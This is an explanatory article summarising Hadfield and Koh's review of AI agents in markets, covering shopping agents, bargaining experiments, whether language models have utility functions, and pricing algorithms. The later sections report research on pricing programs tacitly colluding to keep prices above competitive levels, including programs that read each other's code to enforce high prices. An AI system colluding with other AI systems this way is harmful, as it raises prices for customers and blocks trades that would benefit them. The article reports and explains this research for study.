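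Some mistakes could even help customers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which agents that don't follow their users' preferences exactly can lower prices enough to leave the users better off. For example, if a product is worth $10 to everyone but all the shopping agents refuse to pay more than $6, a seller with no competitors will have to charge $6.

Agents may also bargain for their users. In a standard model, two people take turns proposing how to divide 100 coins, and each refusal shrinks the total by 10%. The first should keep about 52.6 coins and offer 47.4, because the second could get no more than that by refusing and then proposing to keep 52.6% of the remaining 90. Hadfield and Koh report experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which language models bargained broadly as this theory predicts.

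That may not be good for the users. A user who can choose how her agent bargains has a reason to make it stubborn. If both users tell their agents to refuse anything less than 60 of the 100 coins, no deal is possible and both get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom as a possibility, not as a measured result.

### Does a single model have a utility function?

Hadfield and Koh report that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested individual language models and found behaviour consistent with maximising expected utility. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the idea that these models have stable, steerable preferences. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence to settle the matter even for current models, and that the answer may change with the next generation.

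Even if Mazeika and colleagues are right about a particular model, it could still shop badly, because knowing which of two meals is better does not help an agent that pays before the second offer arrives. A market of such models would not need to have a common utility function, just as Carol and Dan's did not, because even copies of one model would work for users with different aims.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

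Sellers can gain at their customers' expense by acting more like a single maximiser. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) in which independent pricing programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They also cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of the same effect in a real market.

One explanation, attributed to Abada and Lambin (2023) and Dou and colleagues (2024), is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. At Carol and Dan's mushroom stalls, each seller earns 3 coins if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one, while a seller who undercuts the other earns 4. Suppose Carol's program tries the low price twice, and by chance Dan's program tries it on the same days. Both sellers earn 1 coin each time. Both programs then rate the low price below the high one and never try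 it again, so neither tests undercutting the other, which would have earned 4 coins.

The programs with low swap regret would not have made this mistake, because they look up what every price would have earned each day. A program that has data only on its own results has to keep trying other prices to find out what they would earn. So the guarantee that programs with low swap regret end up charging the low price doesn't cover every pricing program in use.

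Sellers could also use programs to keep prices high deliberately. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by Tennenholtz (2004) for programs that can read each other's code. Carol and Dan could both use a program that charges the high price if the other program is identical to it, and the low price otherwise. Each would then earn 3 coins. If Carol switched to a program that undercut Dan, his program would detect the difference and charge the low price, and she would earn only 1 coin. Carol and Dan would not need a court to enforce the agreement or a second day on which to punish each other.

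For the two sellers, this solves the problem that kept John and David vetoing each other's pizzas, but it can make the market as a whole miss a gain from trade. If a basket of mushrooms costs 1 coin to grow and a customer values it at 5, she and the seller would both gain from a sale at 3, but at a price of 6 she won't buy it.
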